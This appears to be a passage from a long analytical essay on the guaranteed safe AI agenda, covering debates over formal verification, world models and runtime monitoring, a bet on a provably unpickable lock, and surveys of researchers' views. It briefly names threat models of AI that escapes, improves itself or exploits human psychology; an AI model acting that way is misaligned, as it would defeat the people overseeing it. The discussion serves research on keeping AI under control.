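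The comparison works if the network has learned something people can write down briefly, like the law of gravity. Nobody knows whether most of what a language model has learned can be written down that way. The shortest program that recognises faces as well as a network does might be little more than a list of the network's weights, and verifying it would be no easier than verifying the network. Gross and colleagues had trouble even with a network that only picks the largest of four numbers, which is a reason to expect this to be hard.

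In his reply to the talk, Omohundro put more weight on a different answer, in which people keep the network and demand a proof of each result. He wrote that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could do just as well on any problem that humans want solved. That claim is too broad, as examples in his 2024 paper with Dalrymple and colleagues show. For an AI that translates a program into another language, the specification can require the new program to do the same as the old one. For a medical AI, the paper's specification is that it should precisely diagnose diseases from the patient's symptoms and recommend effective treatment. A verifier can't check this, since nobody has a formal definition of the right diagnosis.

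Ammann claims less than Omohundro, arguing that GSAI suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic effects don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Each application would be narrow, but a standard way of building them could eventually cover many fields. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the cost would fall over time, because a good specification and verifier can serve many models, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each one. This should hold for successive AIs that run the same grid, but an AI that takes on a new kind of work needs a new specification and usually a new world model. General AI is popular largely because it can take on such work without that preparation.

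Hatfield-Dodds also argued that people can't keep AI safe by using it only as a tool, because a few lines of code can turn the tool into an agent. Someone will ask it for the best action, request the answer as commands for a robot, and run the process in a loop. Omohundro answered that formal methods are meant to deal with this, since a protected robot would refuse any command without a valid proof. But a hobbyist's robot might not have that protection. Omohundro himself worried that models small enough to run on a phone might soon be able to cause harm, and nobody could easily keep such models away from unprotected equipment.

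The 2023 paper relies on law to close these gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with the approval of new drugs. The law would require hardware makers to build chips that need a proof to run. If the rule bound everyone, nobody would fall behind competitors by obeying it. The objection about competition would then depend on whether governments will agree on such a rule and enforce it worldwide, which no advance in theorem proving can settle.

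Both sides want more verified software. Dickson expects proofs to be worthwhile for the code that runs power plants and water treatment, and Ammann thinks securing all critical software would be a major achievement even if GSAI went no further. One critic replied that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a hostile state could steal a well-behaved AI from a poorly protected laboratory and use it for its own purposes. On that view, proofs would still be useful even if machine learning outperformed verified software at every task, because the computers that store and run the models also depend on ordinary software.

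## How each side explains the other, and the bet they made

Each side in the argument about world models and DNA synthesisers also tried to explain why the other was so wrong. Omohundro blames a long tradition of careless engineering, while his critics blame advocates who ignore practical experience or claim too much. These explanations are partly claims about history and particular texts, so readers can check them. Two participants also agreed on a physical test and bet money on the result.

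### Sloppy engineers and impractical advocates

In early 2025, Omohundro wrote that ever since Alan Turing proved a property of a program in 1949, "so-called 'experts'" had preferred "sloppy" design to mathematics. He dated the "tragic peak" of this attitude to 1979, when three leading computer scientists published a paper arguing against program proofs. He thinks it set computer science back by decades and that today's insecure software is the result.

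Programmers probably didn't avoid proof mainly out of hostility to it, because chip makers adopted it. In a discussion of the 14 projects that *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed as ways to advance the agenda, a commenter recalled that Intel gave academic researchers millions of dollars for formal methods in the 1990s, after customers found that its Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Omohundro agreed that chip companies support formal methods because their errors are so expensive. A software company can usually fix an error with an update, so it has less reason to pay for a proof. Omohundro also conceded to Dickson that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to use.

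Cost therefore explains much of what Omohundro attributes to attitude, and it also gives him a better argument. If AI systems start to find and exploit every flaw, using unproved software will cost much more than it did in 1979, and people who had good reasons to do without proof then may no longer have them.

Dickson thinks the advocates of provable safety are the ones with the blind spot. He writes that engineers and applied mathematicians have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and he finds it "puzzling" that leading advocates mostly dismiss them. He wonders whether he needs to tell experienced readers that proofs about physical systems cover only rough approximations of how those systems behave.

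But Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote the 2024 paper Dickson is criticising, is also the lead author of a paper that Dickson calls "excellent" and cites among his sources for these limits. So at least one advocate presumably knew the limits well and still thought the agenda worthwhile. Dickson is more convincing when he complains about emphasis, because people can know about a difficulty and still underestimate it. He points out that Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of measuring initial conditions only in a footnote and offer no solution, although collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

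### The co-authorship that Hatfield-Dodds declined

Hatfield-Dodds was familiar with the proposal, having attended the workshop where the authors drafted the 2024 paper, and turned down an offer to co-author it. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, Hatfield-Dodds expressed respect for the authors and strong support for the research as part of a diverse portfolio, but called the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches".

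The comment also argued from safety engineering that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around the technology, so a proof about one component cannot guarantee that the system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds asked the proponents to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on gene editing and pandemic prevention. A simple ban on handling dangerous organisms would also stop people from studying how to defend against them.

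By early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds was blunter, calling GSAI "vaporware" in a reply to Ammann's defence of the agenda. Hatfield-Dodds described as "risible" the claim that people could produce sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful, and quoted the Royal Society's motto, "Nullius in verba" (roughly, "take nobody's word for it"). Hatfield-Dodds thought more papers full of details would not help and wanted a demonstration instead.

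One objection in that comment seems to come from two meanings of "guarantee". Hatfield-Dodds thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they already had a guarantee. To a control engineer, a guarantee depends on assumptions that a monitor can check. In ordinary English, a guarantee that needs monitoring is a weak one, and the name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests the ordinary meaning.

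A supporter replied that "vaporware" was unfair. The 2024 paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests, and no GSAI researcher the supporter knew of had promised major results for 2024. Several of them thought it better to clarify the concepts first and let improving AI tools do more of the work later. The supporter also rejected a comparison with *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game released 14 years after it was announced. The reply was fair at the time, but it is weaker now that the paper is two and a half years old and AI can write difficult proofs.

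Other supporters said they had never made the promise that critics were attacking. They see GSAI as a slice of Swiss cheese, a common image in safety engineering for a safeguard that has holes but is still useful if other safeguards have holes in different places. Dougherty (2024) launched a monthly newsletter about GSAI with *July 2024 welcome edition*, and later set out this view in an October 2025 post, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. Dougherty argues that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. Dougherty says that earlier position papers "caused problems" by taking the opposite stance, and has since rebranded the newsletter around using formal methods to secure AI systems.

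Omohundro hasn't joined this retreat. According to Dougherty, he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace layers of imperfect defences. So advocates do claim different things. Another supporter remarked that if most of them really do think in terms of such layers (the "Swiss cheese" model), "guaranteed safe AI" is a misnomer.

### Whether the claims shift

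Hatfield-Dodds's most serious charge was that advocates change the subject. When they argue that GSAI is feasible, they describe well-understood, closed domains that exclude ordinary language. When they argue that it is important, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds conceded that the two claims often come from different people. Four of the main texts compare as follows:

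| Text | What needs a guarantee | What people could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Powerful AGI | Powerful AGI, "soon", with the help of advanced AI |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, May 2024 | Highly autonomous and general AI, and AI in safety-critical uses | Transport systems at first, and eventually tasks as open as medical diagnosis |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro, August 2024 | A society that may have superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029 | Software at first, then chips, locks and other equipment |
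| Ammann, early 2025 | AI that might escape, improve itself or exploit human psychology | Uses that science understands well, such as electricity grids, but not chatbots |

The 2023 paper may claim too much, but its claims about feasibility are as broad as its claims about importance. Over the next two years the claims about feasibility narrowed, partly in response to criticism, while the claims about importance hardly changed. The gap that Hatfield-Dodds describes appears within Ammann's text, so there it can't be the result of different people saying different things.

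The two positions are compatible, because an AI can be dangerous in general and still have a narrow job, such as proposing settings for an electricity grid through a gatekeeper. But the argument for GSAI's importance then supports less than it seems to. Ammann's summary of the 2024 paper is that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate high-confidence safety guarantees. If nobody can give such a guarantee for a chatbot, this requirement would effectively ban very capable chatbots. The critic who had asked about modelling human psychology wanted advocates to say so directly if their proposal amounted to "don't build such AIs". That request is fair, and Ammann's admission that GSAI doesn't suit chatbots only partly answers it.

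A commenter who had worked on provable security in cryptography noticed the same gap in August 2024. Goldhaber and Omohundro had begun by discussing superhuman AI, but when the commenter asked how anyone could formalise human values, Omohundro talked about proving that voting systems and prediction markets follow their own rules. The commenter thought this was more feasible, but no longer saw how the agenda could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that the modest goals were only a first stage, which the later stages required. His answer is coherent, but it makes the agenda's importance depend on stages that he and others were still working out.

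Hatfield-Dodds also objected that advocates present GSAI as a complement to current practice while calling current practice irresponsible. The two claims are compatible, since inadequate safeguards are a common reason to add another. Critics have also contributed to the impression that advocates' claims shift. Combining the boldest sentence from each text produces a position that no advocate holds. One commenter accused Dickson of criticising the extreme claims in the 2023 paper and then treating the 2024 proposal as essentially the same.

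### An older quarrel about proofs that nobody reads

The paper Omohundro blames is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). It starts with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal, whose referees look for mistakes. If the proof survives, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their work, and every use is another chance to find an error. It took eleven years, for example, for Percy Heawood to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof alone doesn't make a theorem trustworthy, and that people trust it because of the social process that follows.

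They argued that proofs about programs can never go through this process because they are long, shallow and extremely dull. They imagined a programmer who gets back 20,000 lines of proof for a 300-line program. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote, so people could only believe it blindly. They also called fully automatic verifiers "out of the question".

De Millo and colleagues worried about even a successful verifier, because designers who are convinced that a system can't fail tend to remove its backups, so when it does fail, the failure is catastrophic. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected people to verify every program.

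The journal printed a selection of responses that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Many practitioners were delighted. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, was grateful to learn why he shouldn't look for proofs of his company's programs. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, couldn't recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which urgent fixes and routine debugging took only about 8 per cent of staff time (17 per cent of the 48 per cent spent on maintaining and improving existing software). Hill thought the expensive mistakes were in specifications, and that avoiding those mistakes was much more urgent than proving that programs met their specifications.

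Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on program correctness, compared programmers who only test to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing examples. He wrote that a program without any demonstration of its correctness is just a conjecture. He noted that the journal's rules for publishing programs covered indentation and dialects of Fortran but didn't require authors to show that their programs worked. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport said that the 1979 paper had contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them. Supporters of GSAI make a similar complaint about Dickson.

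Another letter came from a verification researcher who answered the paper point by point. To the claim that nobody gets excited about a program proof, the researcher replied with a story. A colleague couldn't show that a certain sorting program always finishes, because its position I in a list of 100 numbers moves back and forth. The researcher thought of the solution about a mile down the motorway and rushed back to share it. If U is the number of pairs in the wrong order, the quantity

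2U − I + 99

falls by at least 1 in every round and can't go below zero, so the program must stop. (Control engineers use Lyapunov functions in much the same way.) The researcher compared the finished formal proof to the machine code that a compiler produces. Nobody reads that either, but people trust the compiler.

The same letter granted that people can prove a program meets its specification but can't prove that the specification is what users want. Its other example, the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, works less well. The letter blamed designers who gave no thought to proving that their bridges would stand, but the bridge's engineers had calculated its strength against steady wind. Their calculations failed because their model left out how wind could make the deck twist back and forth until it broke.

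The sociologist Donald MacKenzie later interviewed many scientists and engineers for *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history that covers this dispute. According to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis, he argues that modern culture has two ideals of proof, the kind human mathematicians traditionally produce and the formal kind that machines can check. He isn't dogmatic about which is right, and a review in American Scientist credits the book with letting both sides state their case. Another review, Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, mentions that formally verified systems fell out of favour because of their delays and costs. This is further evidence that Omohundro blames one hostile paper too much.

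That paper's prediction about unread proofs has failed. Nobody has to read the whole seL4 proof, because a small program checks every step. In 1945 *Time* magazine wrongly announced that Hans Rademacher had solved the Riemann hypothesis. When AI produced a proof in 2026, mathematicians could check it by machine. For proofs written in a proof assistant, software now does most of the verification that De Millo and colleagues thought only a community of readers could do.

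Their point about specifications has held up much better. They argued that the step from a person's informal wishes to a formal program must itself be informal. In GSAI that step also includes the world model, and no checker can confirm it, so a social process is still necessary. A specification for an electricity grid is more trustworthy if engineers, operators and hired attackers have all read it and tried to break it, which they can only do if it's short and clear enough to read. The thousands of lines of unread definitions behind the 2026 proof about finite simple groups are a warning that AI can make specifications as unreadable as proofs.

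In the 1979 dispute, De Millo and colleagues rejected the excuse that program verification was a young field. They pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system, and they doubted there would ever be many verified systems. The seL4 team published its proof 30 years later. A lack of demonstrations is therefore weak evidence about what is possible in the long run, which counts against dismissing GSAI as vaporware. But people who expect superhuman AI within a few years can't wait 30 years for the first convincing example.

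The dispute over GSAI, unlike the one in 1979, is mainly about the physical world. Its closest precedent on this point is a later argument by the philosopher James Fetzer, which MacKenzie's history also covers. Fetzer called program verification a category mistake, because mathematics can establish facts about an abstract program but not about what a physical machine will do when it runs. Dickson similarly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Proponents can accept this and still ask how accurate a model of a particular machine needs to be, which people can test.

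### A bet on a lock

One project on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list was a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and Goldhaber agreed that it was a compact crux for many parts of the agenda. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute. This one is compact because a lock has only a few metal parts and no neural network, yet the project still needs all three components of GSAI. Someone has to specify what counts as picking, model the metal and the attacker's tools, and verify that no permitted attack opens the lock, after which real attackers can test it.

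Omohundro declined to bet, saying he thought that such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted and staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. They agreed on these outcomes:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, nobody has a design with a proof that it can't be picked, or nobody has made three matching locks from it | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| The locks exist, and someone picks one by the end of 2027 | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
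| The locks exist, and credible experts have tried and failed by the end of 2027 | Goldhaber wins |
| It's unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or no credible expert tries | Both give half their stake to charity |

The lock design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick it must be able to study it in advance. Goldhaber at first thought one prototype would be enough to make the experiment important. Hatfield-Dodds wanted three so that a challenge could continue if someone damaged one. They suggested a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and chose a member of the team behind the forum LessWrong to settle disputes.

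At these odds Goldhaber didn't have to think the lock likely. Leaving aside the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even if the probability p of winning satisfies

10,000p = 1,000(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds, on the other hand, had to be more than 91 per cent sure.

The hardest part may be defining "picking". In a common type of lock, the key lifts several pins, each to its own height. Six pins with ten possible heights each allow a million possible keys. But a picker who can feel when one pin is right can work on the pins separately and needs at most 60 attempts. Omohundro would therefore separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that the attacker can't learn anything about the correct key. One could state this precisely by requiring that two locks with different keys react identically to any key that opens neither.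 The world model would then have to cover every reaction an attacker might detect, including faint sounds and tiny movements.

Even that definition wouldn't settle every case. If the lock had only 1,000 possible keys, the bet's minimum, someone could make them all, try one every ten seconds, and open it in under three hours. One commenter asked about a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable teeth. Another asked whether any surprising but non-destructive machine would count, and assumed that a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket would not. A third argued against settling the definition before the bet, because finding a good one is a large part of what the project has to achieve. The third commenter had a point, because if the bettors supplied the specification, the verifiers would have to do only the easier part of the work.

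Whether a lock is unpickable depends on how "unpickable" is defined. According to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026), an inventor built a lock that carries the key away from the keyhole before testing it, and sent copies to experienced lock pickers. One of them put in a blank key, turned it gently, filed it where the pins had left marks, and repeated this for more than an hour until the lock opened. This technique, called impressioning, makes a working key instead of moving the pins with a tool. The lock had no formal proof, but even a correct proof that no tool can move the pins into place might not rule out impressioning. Hackaday observes that some people would still call a lock unpickable if opening it takes over an hour of filing.

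Goldhaber later reported that the probability of winning had fallen below 10 per cent. Goldhaber had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical equipment to start within six months, and none had. Goldhaber didn't concede because it was unclear how much AI alone might speed up the work. An estimate just under 10 per cent is close to the break-even point, so the bet wasn't necessarily a bad one. By early December 2026 neither bettor had announced a result, and there was no sign of a formally verified lock. With less than four weeks until the first deadline, Hatfield-Dodds is very likely to win.

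If nobody has tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It would support the accusation of vaporware, because advocates had a small, cheap test that both sides respected and nobody carried it out. But people may have had more important work to do. Hatfield-Dodds had been willing to discuss a bet that would count only if someone registered an attempt. They would have learned more about feasibility from that bet, but it would not have tested the prediction that nobody would try.

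If someone picked a verified lock, the result would be much more informative, because people could find out whether the fault was in the definition of picking, the model of the metal or the lock's manufacture. If experts failed to pick it, critics would have to accept that people can write a sound and useful world model for at least one physical device under attack. The best evidence would come from giving the same experts the same time with a similar unverified lock, since experts sometimes fail to open those too. Even a clear success for the verified lock would do little to answer the objection about chatbots, because a lock's designer can choose every part that an attacker touches, but nobody can redesign the person who reads a chatbot's answer.

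## Does training predict the judgment?

Researchers trained in formal methods, programming languages, control theory and machine learning learn different lessons about proof, but they may not hold the views one would expect. If training explains much of the dispute, knowing what a researcher studied should help predict what they think of GSAI. The researchers who proposed GSAI are the obvious place to start.

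### The seventeen authors

Dalrymple and colleagues list their employers in the 2024 paper but not their training, so any count involves some judgment. This is a rough one, by the field in which each author made a name:

| Field | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods and logic | Abate, Barrett, Halpern, Seshia, Wing | 5 |
| Machine learning and AI | Bengio, Russell, Skalse, Szegedy | 4 |
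| Physics | Omohundro, Tegmark | 2 |
| Computational cognitive science | Tan, Tenenbaum | 2 |
| Control and robotics | Zhao | 1 |
| Mixed or other | Ammann, Dalrymple, Goldhaber | 3 |

Several authors could go in another row. Abate works on control as well as verification. Omohundro moved from physics into programming languages and machine learning. Szegedy earned a doctorate in mathematics and worked on chip design before turning to neural networks. But formal methods researchers would not be a majority under any reasonable sorting, and nearly as many authors came from machine learning. That would be surprising if training in machine learning simply led people to dismiss proof.

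Many of the authors also supported GSAI before they wrote the paper. They cite seven earlier agendas, from 2020 to 2024, as central examples of GSAI, and at least one of the seventeen wrote or co-wrote each of them. So the table shows which fields a group of existing supporters came from, not how training in one of those fields affects people in general.

### People who do not fit

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, signed Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, though someone with his background might be expected to predict a vacuous bound and ask for a demonstration. (The Bengio who worked on the random-label experiment is his brother Samy.) His decision is less surprising given that the definition also accepts an estimate of an upper bound when neither a proof nor a reliable upper bound is available, provided the estimate converges as computing power grows. Bengio's own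 proposal from that year, a "Bayesian oracle" that weighs rival theories of the world and estimates the risk of harm, is much closer to machine learning than to the seL4 proof.

Christian Szegedy was the lead author of the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, which later led many machine learning researchers to distrust any argument for a defence. By 2020 he was working on AI that translates ordinary mathematics into a form machines can check. He is a clear exception if he counts as a machine learning researcher, but much less of one if his doctorate counts as his training.

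Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a property-based testing library, is the best-known critic with a background close to verification. That background could lead someone to favor GSAI, because property-based testing needs a precisely stated property, as a proof does. It could also lead them to think proof unnecessary, because the testing works without one. Hatfield-Dodds has also co-written research on the inner workings of neural networks, which makes either prediction even less certain.

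Rohin Shah began a PhD in program synthesis and now leads alignment work at Google DeepMind. Jan Leike's early research was on automatically proving that programs terminate, which the letter writer of 1979 did by hand for a sorting program. Leike then moved into machine learning and led empirical alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. These two are weaker exceptions than Hatfield-Dodds, because someone can think GSAI is valuable and still prefer to work on something else.

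The case of Hatfield-Dodds shows a weakness in explaining researchers' judgments by their training. Formal methods teaches people to distrust both unproved systems and specifications, and these habits favour opposite sides, so the training can account for whichever side a verification researcher takes. The explanation is testable only if someone says in advance which way a given training should push people, and on which question.

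### Why these names give no rate

Five of the seventeen authors came from formal methods or logic. This count doesn't measure what share of researchers in those fields agree with the authors, which we need to know to judge whether training predicts the judgment.

The two can differ enormously. Suppose there are 5,000 experts in formal methods, the upper limit in the 2006 estimate that Fisher and colleagues cite, and suppose for illustration that there are 200,000 machine learning researchers. The shares who signed are then

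5 / 5,000 = 0.1 per cent and 4 / 200,000 = 0.002 per cent

On these numbers, a formal methods expert was 50 times as likely to sign as a machine learning researcher. But 99.9 per cent of the formal methods experts didn't sign either. Neither figure measures opinion, because almost none of these people were offered the chance to sign.

The list of exceptions has a different flaw, which is that anyone who looks for exceptions will find some, even if training matters a great deal. If 60 per cent of formal methods experts and 30 per cent of machine learning researchers favoured GSAI, training would be a useful guide to their views. Yet 2,000 of the 5,000 formal methods experts would still oppose it or have no view, and 60,000 of the 200,000 machine learning researchers would support it. A handful of exceptions can show that training doesn't determine what people think, but it could still make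 some views more likely.

To estimate a rate, someone would have to put the same question to a random sample from each field.

### Where specialists rank formal verification

The nearest thing to such evidence is a survey of research priorities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. They scored each area from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed with two statements:

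- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

These roughly correspond to the relevance and the feasibility of a proof. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores to rank the 76 areas that enough people had rated:

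| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 68 |
| Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 72 |

GSAI falls under verifiable architectures, and O'Brien and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as an example of that area. Formal verification ranked 43rd on importance and tied for 61st on tractability, so its raters seem to have doubted its feasibility more than its relevance. Respondents ranked the theory of deep learning even lower, so they were not singling out verification. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred practical evaluation to theoretical work in general.

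Raters disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. The tractability scores for verifiable architectures had a variance of 2.97, compared with 0.44 for monitoring agents. Twelve people whose answers were spread evenly from 1 to 5 would produce a variance of only about 2, so its raters must have clustered towards the two extremes.

With only twelve raters so divided, the rank of 45th means little. The usual margin of error for the average tractability score is

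2 × √(2.97 / 12) ≈ 1

so the average among all such specialists could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.3. Even if the importance score is exactly right, that range would put the area anywhere from about 17th to 67th. The question also disadvantaged slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because it asked about progress within two years.

O'Brien and colleagues don't report the scores by field, so their survey can't show whether training predicts them. They asked for each person's main expertise, and 84 per cent of those who described their background chose machine learning and AI or computer science and engineering. But a verification researcher and a compiler writer could both choose computer science, and ten of the 53 respondents skipped the background questions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask for people's areas of expertise and use the answers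 in the analysis. The 2020 survey by Garavel and colleagues can't answer the question either, because they surveyed only formal methods experts and asked them different questions.

The ranks are also hard to compare because respondents rated areas within the broad categories they had chosen as matching their expertise. The eleven people who rated formal verification had chosen "theoretical foundations and provable safety", and mostly different people rated the monitoring of agents. The comparison is fair only if specialists in every field judge their own subject equally strictly.

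### Are specialists harder on their own field?

Economists and management researchers have measured this in medicine, with conflicting results.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The organisers recruited 142 evaluators from inside and outside that specialty and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

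Each proposal went to evaluators both near to its subject and far from it, so differences in proposal quality can't explain the result. Each evaluator also scored both near and distant proposals, so the result can't come from some evaluators being harsher than others.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The variation in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale, a large effect given that the standard deviation of the scores was 1.7 points after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. They calculated that if only the closest experts had scored the proposals, each would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking on average. They attribute the lower scores to experts noticing more of a proposal's faults. Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar amount.

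In a working draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) found the opposite at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse relatedness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, though their scientific qualifications are similar. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase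 in the application's quality.

This could mean that reviewers favour their own field, or that they are better at recognising good work in it. Li separates the two with a simple model. A reviewer recommends a proposal if

(expected quality) + B > U

where U is the value of spending the money elsewhere and B is the reviewer's bias, which is zero for unrelated work. A positive B helps every related applicant, good or bad. Expertise makes the estimate of quality more accurate, so it helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. To measure the quality of rejected applications too, Li looked for papers that the applicants published on the same work anyway, and counted how often other scientists cited them.

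The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that evaluators are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise weakly outweighs the harm from their bias. Li estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent (American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*, 2017).

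The two results may be compatible. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and could direct money to their own specialty, while the medical school's evaluators judged anonymous ideas. People also tend to cite work they find useful, so Li's "related" reviewers may already have thought well of the applicant. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a third study that supports the harsher result, since the toughest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

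The two patterns predict opposite judgments of GSAI. If verification researchers behave like the medical school's evaluators, they should be harder on GSAI than outsiders are, because they can see what is missing. The enthusiast for proof-carrying code who called the AI proposals "wildly unrealistic" fits this pattern, and so does Bengio, who works further from verification and admired the idea. If verification researchers behave like the NIH reviewers, they should favour GSAI because it would bring attention and money to their field. We therefore can't predict whether experts will favour a proposal from how close they are to it.

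Both studies also compare medical researchers with one another. They measure the effect of knowing a subject well, but not the effect of learning to trust proofs rather than experiments.

### Ten researchers from one field

Before attributing disagreement to differences in training, we need to know how often people with similar training agree. Baig, Joren and Benton measured this in *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026. They recruited ten empirical AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model used real proposals in empirical safety research as a starting point to write 135 new ones, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

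Baig and colleagues took pairs of proposals and checked whether researchers who hadn't discussed them together preferred the same one. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent agreement:

| Scores compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, all scores | 53% |
| After discussion, all scores | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence only | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
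| Final benchmark of 92 clear-cut pairs | 77% (estimate) |

Discussion alone did not bring the two groups closer together. Agreement rose clearly above chance only when a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgments, and only if the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

So even in a single field, specialists agree little more often than chance on a first reading. If a verification researcher and a machine learning researcher disagreed about half of a similar set of proposals, that wouldn't be evidence that training divides them. What matters is the difference

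(agreement within fields) − (agreement between fields)

and nobody can calculate it from *TASTE*, because all ten researchers do empirical work.

The low figure is partly due to the task. The AI wrote every proposal, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weaker ones, so many pairs were probably close in quality. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals. The choice between funding GSAI and funding tests of existing models is much starker, and people might agree on it more within a field and less between fields.

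Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used AI to classify the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
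| It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Training could plausibly affect what researchers expect the facts to be, how they weigh different virtues and what earlier work they know. Together these make up 53 per cent, but these ten people differed on all three despite working in the same field. Misreading, confusing text and ambiguity account for another 28 per cent.

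### Four explanations of a difference between fields

Even if a well-designed survey found that verification researchers view GSAI more favorably than machine learning researchers do, there would be at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

Researchers who disagree might be answering different questions. This explains much of the public exchange, including much of the argument about DNA synthesisers. O'Brien and colleagues' description of "formal verification of AI systems" is also broad, ranging from resistance to adversarial inputs to any stated safety property, so one respondent may have pictured a neural network and another a gatekeeper.

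A survey with more precise wording would help test this explanation. It could ask how likely it is that, by 2030, someone will publish a machine-checked proof that an AI controller keeps a particular electricity grid within stated limits. If the gap between the fields disappeared, that would suggest the apparent effect of training came largely from a misunderstanding. More precise wording probably wouldn't settle the argument about whether anyone can model human psychology, because both sides understood that question and still disagreed.

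**People might choose fields that suit the judgment they already have.** A student who dislikes unresolved questions may be drawn to formal methods, and one who likes to tinker may prefer machine learning. Li makes a similar point about NIH reviewers, who chose their research areas and then spent years working in them. To separate choice from training, researchers could survey students before and after their first verification course and compare them with students who chose machine learning. If support for GSAI rose from 50 to 60 per cent among the verification students and stayed at 30 per cent among the machine learning students, then 20 points of the final 30-point gap existed before the courses began, and only the other 10 could be an effect of what the courses taught.

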